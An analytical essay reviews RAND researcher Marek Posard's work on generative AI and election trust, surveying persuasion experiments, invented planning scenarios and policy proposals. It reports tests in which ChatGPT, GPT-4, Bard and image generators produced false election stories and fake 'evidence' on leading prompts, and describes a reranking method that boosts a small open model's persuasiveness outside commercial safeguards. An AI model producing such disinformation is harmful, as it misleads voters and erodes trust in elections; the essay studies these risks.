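# Marek N. Posard on generative AI and the manipulation of elections and public opinion

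## Posard's argument about AI and trust in elections

Marek N. Posard is a military sociologist at RAND, a US policy research organisation, who has studied foreign interference in American elections since before ChatGPT existed. His writing on AI concerns influence operations, which are organised, often covert efforts to change what a population believes, discusses or does. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, makes some of this work cheaper. Models that generate text, including those behind ChatGPT, are called large language models (LLMs). Posard is more concerned with whether people believe an election's result than with fakes that change how they vote, which have been the focus of much of the public worry about these tools.

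Most of Posard's research uses surveys, experiments or qualitative methods, according to the National Press Foundation, which had him brief journalists on Russian disinformation in 2021. (Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive; misinformation is false content spread for any reason.) Much of his work is unrelated to elections, including studies of unit cohesion, military families and how to model the will to fight.

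His election research appeared in a four-part RAND series for the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Posard was lead author of the first part, a 2020 review of what researchers already knew about foreign operations, which drew attention to "reflexive control", an old technique of Russian information warfare. According to Governing magazine's *Understanding Foreign Interference in the Election*, which drew on an interview with him, the operator assumes that two groups are already enemies and tries to make it worse. Posard told journalists much the same in the National Press Foundation's *Russian Disinformation 2021*, saying the aims were to provoke emotional reactions, inflame partisanship, and keep the country from reaching any consensus.

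### What people could do without AI

The second part of the series, *Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*, searched for such an operation while it was running. Marcellino, Johnson, Posard and a fourth colleague collected 2.2 million tweets about the coming presidential election, which 630,391 accounts had posted between 1 January and 6 May 2020. A few fake accounts are hard to spot among that many, so the team first used an algorithm to group accounts that often replied to or retweeted one another. The researchers read tweets from the resulting communities and labelled them pro-Biden, pro-Trump, libertarian and so on. They then looked for suspicious accounts in each community and compared the communities.

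The researchers first looked for trolls, which they defined as fake personas pushing hyperpartisan themes. They trained a machine-learning model on the posts of about 800 known trolls from the 2016 election. Those accounts appeared to belong to Americans, but workers at Russia's Internet Research Agency controlled them. The model then scored each 2020 account on how closely it resembled the known trolls. The researchers reviewed 130 of the highest-scoring accounts by hand and judged that only two belonged to real people. The rest wrote little or nothing of their own, retweeted day and night, and posted only about politics, never about family or hobbies. Accounts with lower scores looked more human. They wrote some posts in idiomatic American English, made jokes, and gave replies that required knowledge of American culture.

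While checking the likely trolls, the team also noticed accounts with enormous numbers of connections and almost no conversation. They called these superconnectors and defined them as accounts that followed more than 4,500 others and had fewer than 1.2 followers for each account they followed. A network of them can spread a message very fast. About 2.5 per cent of accounts in a sample of talk about sports, films and games fitted the definition, compared with 21.25 per cent in the pro-Trump community and 11.4 per cent in a strongly anti-Trump community discussing impeachment.

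Accounts with high troll scores were also concentrated in certain communities, though less strongly. Spread evenly, they would have made up 5 per cent of every community, but they made up 8.1 per cent of the pro-Trump community, 6.3 per cent of the libertarians and 6.0 per cent of the anti-Trump impeachment group. Troll-like accounts on the right called Democrats communists, and those on the left called Republicans fascists. In the pro-Biden community, such accounts attacked Biden or praised his rival Bernie Sanders, so the researchers inferred that whoever ran them preferred Trump.

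It is less clear who did run them. Marcellino and colleagues thought the effort was coordinated and likely foreign, and noted that it matched Russia's earlier tactics, but said they could not firmly attribute it to anyone. They were right to be careful, because trolls were already hard to tell from sincere partisans when people wrote the posts. A model trained on Russian trolls from 2016 finds accounts that resemble them, which can include those of angry Americans. The team had built a better model, which reached 97 per cent on the training data, but gave it up for the 2020 tweets because it mistook too many real partisans for trolls.

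### Three kinds of election asset

Posard returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release in *The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology*, which he wrote for the Department of Homeland Security with Michelle Woods, Bilva Chandra and Todd Helmus, a behavioural scientist who had also worked on the Twitter study. They finished most of the work in late 2023, and RAND published it in April 2024.

AI comes fairly late in their argument. They begin with what a successful election requires: everyone entitled to vote can do so, the process and outcome are objectively fair, and the public broadly accepts the outcome. If public acceptance is a requirement, an election can fail even when officials count every vote correctly.

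Posard and colleagues then sort what an election needs into three classes of "assets". Physical assets are the equipment, places and records, such as a voting machine or a county's list of registered voters. Human assets are the people with official duties, such as a volunteer poll worker. Reputational assets are what the public thinks of the other two and its confidence that the outcome was fair. An example would be the general belief that fraud is rare. They admit that the classes overlap.

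The United States has no single national election system, so state and local governments manage most of the machines and people involved. A key claim the authors make is that the handling of these assets in one place can hurt confidence across the state or the whole country, even though a faulty machine in one county miscounts only that county's ballots. A voter in Arizona can't inspect a counting room in Philadelphia, but the presidency may depend on Pennsylvania, and she hears about problems there, perhaps from someone who wants her to be angry. Florida in 2000 is a good example from the authors' history of election disputes. Trouble over ballot-counting in several counties ended with the Supreme Court stopping a recount on which the presidency depended.

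This reasoning also leads them to the "perfect storm" of their subtitle, in which several seemingly unrelated threats strike different assets at the same time. Each threat might be manageable alone, but together they give the public several reasons for doubt, each making the others easier to believe. The authors illustrate this with two invented scenarios meant for use in planning exercises.

### The evidence that trust was already low

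Posard and colleagues rely mainly on Gallup polls to measure public confidence in elections. In 2006, under George W. Bush, 92 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats were very or somewhat confident that votes would be counted accurately. By 2016, under Barack Obama, the figures were 55 per cent for Republicans and 85 per cent for Democrats. In 2022, Democrats were still at 85 per cent, while Republicans had fallen to 40. Posard and colleagues take these figures to show a link between partisanship and claims that elections are crooked.

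Part of the movement probably has a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to trust a system that has just given them what they wanted. In all three years, the party that held the White House was the more confident one. That can't explain all of the movement, though, because Republican confidence fell by 15 points between 2016 and 2022, and Democrats held the White House in both years. Over that period Trump warned of a "rigged election", won in 2016, lost in 2020, and said that the loss was a fraud. In a 2023 Monmouth University poll, which the authors also cite, 30 per cent of Americans believed that Biden had won through voter fraud.

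Gallup published its 2022 figures on 4 November, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so chatbots did not cause the decline in Republican confidence before then.

Posard and his coauthors use court cases to show that all three classes of asset came under attack in 2020. They say they want to avoid partisan arguments, and that court filings leave a clearer record than press conferences because people who file must support their claims under penalty of perjury. Their example for physical assets is Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, which sued Fox News over false claims that its machines had changed or deleted votes. Fox settled for $787 million. Their example for human assets is Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, two election workers in Georgia. Rudy Giuliani, then Trump's lawyer, and others falsely accused them of fraud, and strangers harassed them for it. They sued Giuliani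 for defamation and won a default judgment with damages.

For reputational assets, the authors cite the federal indictment of Trump in August 2023 for conspiring to overturn the result. This is the weakest evidence of the three, since an indictment is an accusation and the case was still pending when they wrote. It also fits its category less well, because much of what prosecutors alleged (false slates of electors, pressure on officials) went well beyond damaging a reputation. Together, however, the three cases support the authors' argument by showing that a false story about a machine, or about two women counting ballots, could turn into a story about the whole election without generative AI.

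### What generative AI is supposed to add

Posard and colleagues make four claims about what the technology changes.

The first is persuasion. Generative AI can produce fluent text and realistic but fake pictures, audio and video, and they think this could make disinformation significantly more persuasive. They support this claim with experiments on AI-written propaganda. They also list fakes that had already circulated in 2023: Trump under arrest in New York, an explosion at the Pentagon, and Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many on the American right despised.

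The next concern is scale. An LLM can draft posts, news articles, blogs and forum comments as fast as anyone wants them. The trolls of 2020 mostly retweeted because writing original posts took effort. If writing takes almost no effort, each fake account can post its own material.

Their third claim, that AI helps to conceal where a message comes from, seems to deserve the most weight because of the Twitter study. The authors write that governments with few fluent English speakers who know American culture stand to gain most. Idiomatic English, jokes and cultural knowledge were the signs the 2020 team had used to judge that an account was human. An LLM can supply all of these, at least in short posts, to an operator who lacks them.

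Finally, the authors expect AI to let people target ever narrower audiences cheaply and with little effort. The content would not be limited to lies about voting. They name abortion, immigration, guns and discrimination as issues that can rouse some voters and discourage others. This is reflexive control again, but AI removes the labour of finding a quarrel that a group is already having and inflaming it.

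All four claims are about what an operator can produce. The authors go further than their evidence when they discuss how the audience responds. They write that the foreign efforts of 2020 confused the public and undermined confidence in elections, and they point to their own Twitter study. That study found suspicious accounts, worked out where they gathered and inferred their purpose, but it did not measure what any reader came to believe. Republican confidence did fall, and the operation was probably real, but neither study links the two.

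The broader argument still holds, because the authors never claimed that AI was the root of the problem. They write that AI could "accelerate" the storm, "exacerbate" its damage and "amplify" existing threats by making it easier to find weak points and attack them on a large scale. Without AI, there would still be distrust, hackable voter rolls and frightened poll workers.

Some of the people using generative AI are domestic. The authors refer to "foreign and domestic actors" when they discuss both LLMs and targeting, and they open the paper by recalling that some American leaders alleged fraud in 2020 before voting had begun. In one of their examples of AI in politics, Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination shared the fake pictures of Trump and Fauci.

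Posard and his co-authors don't estimate how much AI amplifies the problem, and a reader could accept everything they write about trust and still doubt that AI changes much. False claims were already plentiful in 2020, when the president was making them and large news networks repeated them for free. If there were already more than enough, making them cheaper to produce shouldn't matter much. Posard could best reply that lower costs matter to those without a president's audience, such as a foreign agency short of English speakers or a local activist with a grudge against the county clerk. That claim is plausible, and much more modest than some of the predictions that newspapers have attributed to RAND.

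### The other RAND paper

Many of those predictions come from a different paper, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (2023), by William Marcellino, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, who did not include Posard. It is about China, and in particular about astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to imitate a grassroots conversation. The confusion is understandable because Marcellino had led the Twitter study on which Posard worked, and Posard's 2024 paper cites this one. PolitiFact's *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries* attributed to "Rand researchers" the prediction that adversaries might target the entire country with tailored content in 2024, which Marcellino's team had made. Marcellino and Beauchamp-Mustafaga also wrote RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023), a commentary first published in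 *TIME*, without Posard.

The two papers also disagree slightly about what is new. Marcellino's team call better false messages an "incremental improvement". They consider believable messengers the radical change, with thousands of invented people who post about their dogs and last week's game, understand jokes, and only occasionally mention politics. Readers would come to think a view was widespread because so many ordinary people seemed to hold it. Posard and colleagues reasonably cite the earlier paper to support their claim that AI makes disinformation more persuasive, but they emphasize the content, where Marcellino's team thought the change was smaller. Their point about hiding foreign origins is closer to the earlier paper's argument.

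Posard's position on generative AI and public opinion rests mainly on the 2024 paper, which he and three colleagues wrote before the election it was about. No second paper of his on the subject has turned up. He discussed the 2024 paper in May of that year on WhoWhatWhy's podcast *Anatomy of an Election Meltdown* (2024), whose producers advertised the report's "chilling predictions", although he and his colleagues had warned against reading their scenarios as predictions. *Assessing misperceptions online about the security clearance process* (Posard, Beaghley and colleagues, 2023), his other recent work on online falsehoods, is about the vetting of people for access to government secrets.

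## Tests and experiments on AI-written propaganda

Posard and his co-authors cite five studies of what generative AI can do, several of them through news reports. Three tested whether software would produce falsehoods on request. Only the other two, which showed people AI-written text, directly address the claim that AI makes disinformation more persuasive. All five used models from 2023 or earlier, and researchers have since run much larger experiments on newer models.

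### Whether the software complies

NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of websites, keeps a database of false stories in circulation. Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, gave ChatGPT leading prompts about 100 of the database's 1,131 stories. For example, they asked it to describe the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, as the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones would. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, produced 80 of the 100 false stories, though some took as many as five tries. Two months later, Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Despite OpenAI’s Promises, the Company’s New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*, gave GPT-4 the same prompts, and it produced all 100.

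Posard and colleagues report these totals correctly but wrongly add that GPT-4 "offered no disclaimers". It included one in 23 of its 100 responses, compared with 51 for the older model. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023), apparently their source, mentions only "fewer disclosures". The mistake makes little practical difference because, as Brewster and colleagues pointed out, the disclaimers usually came after several paragraphs of falsehood and were easy to delete.

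NewsGuard's analysts counted a response as misinformation even if it went on to debunk the story, and at least one of their prompts told the chatbot to leave out contrary evidence. This was a fair test of what a determined propagandist could get, which was their stated purpose, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary users would come across. When NewsGuard repeated the test in August 2023 with a new sample, ChatGPT-4 produced 98 of 100 false stories and Google's Bard produced 80.

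Logically, a British company that counters disinformation, ran the same kind of test on image generators. According to its *New Research Reveals Scale of Threat Posed by AI-generated Images*, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion accepted more than 85 per cent of prompts asking for "evidence" of false claims. All three accepted a request for a realistic image of a man stuffing ballots into a box in Arizona. Most of the pictures were poor. The Next Web (2023) noted that Midjourney, which made the best ones, also had the strongest moderation.

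In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, ran 40 election prompts through four image generators and got election disinformation in 41 per cent of the 160 attempts. This figure isn't comparable with Logically's 85 per cent, because Logically counted the prompts that a tool accepted, while the Center counted images it judged to be disinformation and used a different mix of tools.

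All of these tests measured whether AI tools would comply with requests. They show that someone who wanted a false article or picture in 2023 could get one within minutes, but not that anyone would have believed it, because nobody tested the results on an audience.

### Persuasion by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) is the study by Georgetown and Stanford researchers that Posard and his co-authors cite. The team started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the article's main point, plus three propaganda pieces on other subjects to set the style, and had it write three versions.

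A December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults covered six topics. Each person read articles on two of them and said how far they agreed with the main claim of each, for instance that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. They also gave their opinion on the other four topics without reading anything, and those answers served as the control.

Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Agreement with GPT-3's version rose to 46.4 per cent when the researchers improved the prompt as a fluent English speaker might, and to 52.7 per cent when they also kept only the best of the three articles on each topic. The last figure probably overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles using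 the survey results, which a propagandist who only read the articles wouldn't have.

Posard and his co-authors correctly write that both kinds of propaganda influenced opinions significantly. But the experiment gives little support to the stronger claim that AI could make disinformation significantly more persuasive. The original propaganda, written without AI, raised agreement by 23 points, and GPT-3's raised it by 19. The advantage for a propagandist is that GPT-3 got nearly the same result with much less work.

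The effects were large partly because people answered straight after reading. It probably also helped that few Americans had a settled view on, for example, whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, another of the six claims. None of the six was about how elections are run. Still, a rumour about a counting room in another county may be more like the Saudi claim than like an opinion of Donald Trump, in that few people have a settled view on it. If so, confidence in elections could be easier to change than votes, as Posard fears, but the experiment didn't test that.

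The other study measured how well people recognise false tweets, not whether the tweets persuade them. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people recruited online to judge whether tweets about vaccines, climate change, a flat Earth and similar subjects were true or false. Twitter users had written some of the tweets and GPT-3 the rest. On average, people recognised 92 per cent of the false tweets written by users as false, and 89 per cent of those written by GPT-3.

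Posard and his co-authors, working from a news report, say that participants were "3-percent less likely" to identify a tweet as false if AI had written it. The drop was three percentage points from 92 per cent, which is also a relative drop of about 3 per cent, so the figure is correct on either reading. Spitale and colleagues call the effect small. Posard and his co-authors don't mention the larger difference for true tweets. Participants recognised 84 per cent of GPT-3's true tweets as true, but only 72 per cent of the human ones. They were therefore more likely to believe a tweet if GPT-3 had written it, whether or not it was true.

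Both experiments are better evidence for the claim that AI helps conceal where a message comes from. Spitale's participants identified GPT-3's tweets as machine-written only 37 per cent of the time. In the other study, the original propaganda had typos and grammatical mistakes, and readers were at least as likely to take GPT-3 for a native English speaker as they were the original writers.

### Newer models that argue back

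Both experiments used GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and readers could not reply to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

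The strongest models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. These are points on a scale, so a ten-point shift doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Messages, which include the posts and articles that Posard and his co-authors describe, were therefore still about two thirds as persuasive as conversations.

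Using many facts worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. A model told to use information gained 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be persuasive. But with the information prompt, the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look like a by-product of producing so many claims. That would make lying less useful to an influence operation than the word "disinformation" suggests.

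The team trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1-8B, a freely available model small enough to run on a laptop. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. This is the more worrying result, because it means an operator can do without the big companies' models and whatever safeguards they have.

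People's views of candidates are harder to shift than their views on issues. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. But Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that they were less consistent than the effects on issues, and several points smaller on average.

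*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude with videos of people making the case, including real campaign adverts, and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and found the chatbots more persuasive. Conversations with them raised the share of people in favour of letting unauthorised immigrants qualify for lower in-state university fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. In a second round in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model and Grok 4 the least, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

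They also failed to reproduce the advantage of facts. The information prompt that had worked so well for Hackenburg's team made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Advice on how to make a chatbot persuasive evidently doesn't carry over from one model to the next. The general finding still holds across models, and the evidence for the persuasion claim, which was weak in 2023, is now much stronger, at least for conversations.

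### Whether tailoring helps

Posard and his co-authors also expect AI to make targeting cheaper and more precise. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), write that most scholars agree microtargeting, or tailoring messages to an individual or a group, is persuasive. They acknowledge a dispute over its assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message.

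The large experiments have found little benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and the more elaborate ones used age, gender, party and other details in training. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and no method added as much as one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. GPT-3's propaganda had worked about equally well across parties and age groups, which also leaves little room for tailoring to improve it.

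These studies fixed the issue in advance and varied how the model argued about it, so they did not test targeting by issue. A foreign operator who wants to inflame existing divisions also chooses the issue, and sends gun owners messages about one dispute and students messages about another. The operator may aim to anger people or keep them from voting rather than change their opinions. Posard's examples of abortion, guns and immigration fit targeting by issue better, so the weak results for personalisation count against only part of the claim.

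### From a survey to an electorate

Every effect so far was measured in recruited participants. In the Lin experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that it isn't clear whether the effects would carry over to real politics. Knowing this might have made participants more resistant, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is biased. But they also paid attention, unlike most targets of propaganda.

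The effects also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained. About a third of the shift in the Lin experiments lasted for some weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A third of a large effect would still be useful to many campaigns, but they would first have to get people into the conversation.

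Chen and colleagues measured how hard that is. In their survey, a chatbot arguing for lower fees for unauthorised immigrants raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained after a month. They then bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw the adverts, 73 wrote at least two messages.

The table applies those figures to an imaginary campaign whose advert reaches a million people.

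| Step | Figure used | Basis | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the advert | 1,000,000 | Assumed | 1,000,000 |
| Write at least two messages | 73 in 8,253 | Measured on Meta | about 8,800 |
| Net gain in supporters straight after the chat | 13 in 100 | Measured in the survey, assumed to hold on Meta | about 1,150 |
| Net gain a month later | 5 in 100 of those who chatted | Measured in the survey, assumed to hold on Meta | about 440 |
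| The same, if people on Meta are half as persuadable | One half | Assumed | about 220 |

The last assumption is a guess with some basis, because the transcripts suggested that survey participants were easier to engage or persuade than people who came through Meta. The effect has shrunk from 13 in 100 to 22 in 100,000, and it is an effect on opinion about university fees, not on votes.

Most of the loss comes at the second step, where more than 99 per cent of people ignore the advert, and a better model can't do much about that. Newer models gained 20 points on the same question, compared with the chatbot's 13. If the chatbot had also gained 20 points and the effect had faded at the same rate, the final figure would rise from about 220 to about 340.

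The calculation would be very different for a persuader who controlled a chatbot that people already used, and who could then reach those people without paying for adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le warn of this danger as people come to rely on AI for political advice. This is a gap in the reassuring argument, but the danger comes from whoever owns or hijacks a popular assistant, and has little to do with the fake accounts and forged articles that Posard and his co-authors had in mind.

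### Cost and scale

Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how people are recruited, and $100 with video adverts. Whether this supports the claim that AI makes influence cheaper depends on how they discounted the effect of adverts. They asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, rather than the median, 14 per cent. For chatbots they assumed that the whole effect would survive. If the median is right, their other figures imply that adverts cost about $7 per voter, far less than chatbots.

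Their accounts also show that each conversation in the first Meta campaign, which offered no payment, cost $3.68. About five cents of that, just over 1 per cent, went on running the AI, and the rest went on finding someone to talk to. Generative AI has made the writing very cheap, and an operator who already has an audience or a network of fake accounts will save proportionally more from that.

None of these experiments tested what Posard and his co-authors meant by scale, which is flooding a conversation with posts. Goldstein and colleagues showed each person one article on a topic. They suggested that many articles making the same point in different words might persuade more and be harder to detect, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The evidence that AI raises output comes from *Generative propaganda*, which studied a Russian-backed news site before and after it adopted AI and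 found that the tools had increased the number and range of its articles. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that readers in an accompanying survey found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. The survey couldn't measure how many Americans read the site.

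## The two invented scenarios and the proposed countermeasures

Posard and colleagues wrote two planning scenarios to explore what happens when AI-written articles appear on the same day as a hacked voter roll, which an experiment with such articles can't show. They based the scenarios loosely on past events and reported threats. In both, Incum Bent of the Incumbent Party runs for president against Chall Enger of the Challenger Party.

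### Stolen emails and missing voters

Bent has a small but growing lead in the polls, and some of Enger's supporters fear that the Incumbent Party will steal the election. Russian intelligence officers have been waiting for Americans to raise that fear. They release emails that hackers took from Bent's campaign staff months earlier. Most are dull, but the officers have added forgeries in which staffers discuss manipulating the results in Ohio and Pennsylvania. News organisations report on the emails even though the FBI has concluded that these additions are fake. Trolls at the Internet Research Agency then use ChatGPT to write authentic-looking tweets that promote the reports and urge Challenger voters to look out for fraud. Hardly anyone notices when an American research institute publishes evidence that the Russian government is behind the tweets.

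Next, Iranian hackers break into voter registration records, which counties keep in Ohio and the state keeps in Pennsylvania. They delete about 20 per cent of the Challenger Party's voters. On election day, some of these people learn at the polls that they aren't on the list. They can still cast provisional ballots, which officials will check against backup records, so nobody need lose their vote because of the hack. But word spreads that polling places are turning Challenger voters away in record numbers. Fake Iranian accounts and real Challenger supporters pass this on, and partisan websites and then national newspapers report it.

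That night Bent leads in both states, with many provisional ballots still unconfirmed. A grainy video appears to show election workers throwing ballots into a bin. Its location is unknown, but posts claim it is Philadelphia. Photographs and supposed eyewitness accounts follow. The scenario ends without a final result.

Most of this would work without AI. People can forge emails by hand, and deleting records from a database is ordinary hacking. ChatGPT saves the trolls labour and improves their English, but the same agency's employees wrote their own posts in 2016. It is less clear whether the ballot images need AI. The authors never describe the video or photographs as synthetic, although their heading for this part refers to AI-generated imagery. Someone could stage such a video with a few actors, or put a false caption on a real one.

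### A water outage before election day

In the other scenario, ransomware (malicious software that locks computers until the owner pays) shuts down water and wastewater utilities in two swing states days before the vote. The affected districts lean towards the Incumbent Party. Bottled water sells out, businesses close, and residents with cars and somewhere to go leave the area, too late to request postal ballots. Federal authorities suspect a foreign adversary but can't prove it.

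Local officials ask the states' governors to let displaced people cast provisional ballots where they are staying, to allow more time for counting, and to open extra polling places for residents who did not leave. The governors, who belong to the Challenger Party, agree after some delay. Several partisan political action committees sue, alleging fraud, and the courts will take months to decide.

Social media fills with claims that the attack was an "inside job" and that Bent is using it to rig the vote. Thousands of accounts share a recording of a conference call in which Bent, the governors and federal emergency officials seem to discuss how many ballots they can collect from people who don't turn up to vote. Experts trace many of the original messages to Russia, China and other foreign sources, and find that AI generated the audio. American activists organise on Telegram to deliver flyers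 that falsely announce that the election has been postponed by a week.

Turnout in the affected counties falls well below normal. Bent narrowly wins after a two-week count, and false stories about the motive for the attacks spread more widely. Several Challenger states try to submit alternative slates of electors, but Congress certifies the result.

Only the recording clearly benefits from AI, because imitating several well-known people in conversation would otherwise take skilled mimics. The ransomware and the paper flyers, which do the most direct harm to voting, don't require AI. Posard and his co-authors also expect AI to help attackers find weak points, but no hacker in either scenario uses it.

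### What the scenarios can and cannot show

In both scenarios, an attack on one kind of election asset can damage another. Provisional ballots would repair most of the damage from deleting voter records, a physical asset, but the deletion would still give the fraud story some truth because voters really did find their names missing. In the other scenario, officials really did change the voting rules at the last minute. A hack can cause real disruption that makes false evidence produced by generative AI easier to believe. This is the most useful idea in the scenarios, and it makes AI less central than the press coverage of the paper suggested.

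The scenarios don't show how likely such a storm is, and the authors give no probabilities. Each added step makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a scenario requires five independent events, each with an even chance, the chance that all five happen is 1 in 32. Some of the steps are not independent, since the Russians act because Americans already suspect fraud. But the Iranian hack doesn't depend on the Russian leak, and the authors don't explain why both would happen in the same election.

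Posard and his co-authors also chose how the public would react, so the scenarios are not evidence that people would believe the fakes. They are more useful for working through the questions attached to them, such as what state and local officials would do if foreign hackers really had compromised their voter rolls. Officials can do that in an exercise without knowing how likely the attack is.

### The three recommendations

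Posard and his co-authors propose three priorities for the federal officials who protect critical infrastructure, which includes elections.

They first want federal agencies to make the public more aware of influence operations. Agencies should enlist trusted nonpartisan partners, such as cybersecurity experts, to expose campaigns on the platforms where they run and explain how the campaigns use generative AI. The authors think that this, combined with consistent messages from all levels of government, could be the most important thing officials can do. As safeguards, they say agencies must weigh any intervention against the free-speech rights of users and platforms, and warnings should come from state and local officials as well as Washington, so that those in power can't use claims of interference for partisan ends. Posard had already argued for local involvement in his interview with Governing,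 calling local government "a key driver in finding consensus".

They also want more federal support to help state and local governments secure voter rolls and equipment, counter disinformation and protect their staff. Death threats after 2020 had made election workers harder to recruit. The authors point to the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, for training, shared information and help with incidents.

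Third, they propose that officials rehearse with scenarios like the two above, adapted to local conditions. The exercises must be transparent and nonpartisan and must not give any candidate an advantage, even by accident. They admit that more study is needed on how to guarantee this.

None of these measures restricts AI or is addressed to the companies that make it. This is odd, because the authors also write that 2024 would "almost certainly not be spared" without significant regulation by government or the industry itself. They may have left regulation out because the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsored the work, doesn't write the rules for AI companies.

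Two of the four authors, Helmus and Chandra (2024), discussed the same subject in another RAND paper that month, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses*. They also consider dangers beyond elections, such as the empowerment of violent or criminal groups. They summarise the strengths and limits of the main policy proposals but do not recommend any, although RAND promises "tangible and detailed" solutions in the abstract. Chandra (2024) is more definite in a paper written alone, *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, calling for images to carry information about their origin in a form that different systems can read, and for government to hold technology companies accountable.

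Brookings' *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* argues against rules of this kind, at least for political adverts. It finds little evidence that watermarks or disclaimers would prevent the harm, and argues that it hardly matters whether someone made a deceptive picture with AI or Photoshop. It proposes regulating harm to elections whatever the tool. That fits Posard's scenarios rather well, since much of the damage in them comes from forgery, hacking and paper.

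### Whether exposing an operation works

The recommendation on public awareness depends on exposing manipulation, but this repeatedly fails in the authors' own scenarios. The FBI's finding doesn't stop news organisations from reporting on the forged emails, the research institute's evidence goes almost unnoticed, and false stories about the water attack spread after experts have identified the fake recording. In an endnote, Posard and his co-authors add that news outlets and social media users paid little attention to RAND's findings about suspicious Twitter accounts in 2020.

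Their example of successful exposure also dates from 2020. Iranian hackers posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, sent threatening emails to Democratic voters in several states, and American intelligence agencies publicly identified them during the election. The authors give no evidence of how this affected voters. The case made a better news story than the Twitter study because it had a named culprit, obvious victims and a government announcement, while the Twitter researchers had accounts that looked Russian but no firm attribution. If that explains the difference in attention, exposure works best when it comes from people with access to intelligence. In 2024 the FBI publicly identified several falsified videos, according to the R Street Institute.

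Posard had also helped test what happens when people learn that a post is foreign. He, Helmus and two colleagues ran a randomised trial for the third part of the California series. According to RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark* (2020), more than 1,500 Facebook users saw memes that Russia had used in 2016. The researchers told some participants where the memes came from, and showed some a short media literacy video from a partnership with the non-profit IREX.

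The memes provoked strong partisan reactions, as their makers presumably wanted. Participants who learned the source were less likely to respond positively to memes that matched their own politics. But in the sample as a whole, the only statistically significant effect of this knowledge on liking or sharing was fewer "likes" for patriotic, pro-American memes.

The effects were stronger in two partisan groups: left-leaning people who read the New York Times, and right-leaning people who got their news from Fox or outlets further to the right. Both groups were less inclined to like memes that suited their views once they knew Russia was the source. The video reduced likes in the right-wing group but, according to ScienceAlert, not among left-leaning users. RAND's newsletter made the result sound more general than it was by reporting that Facebook users were less inclined to like a post they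 knew to be foreign.

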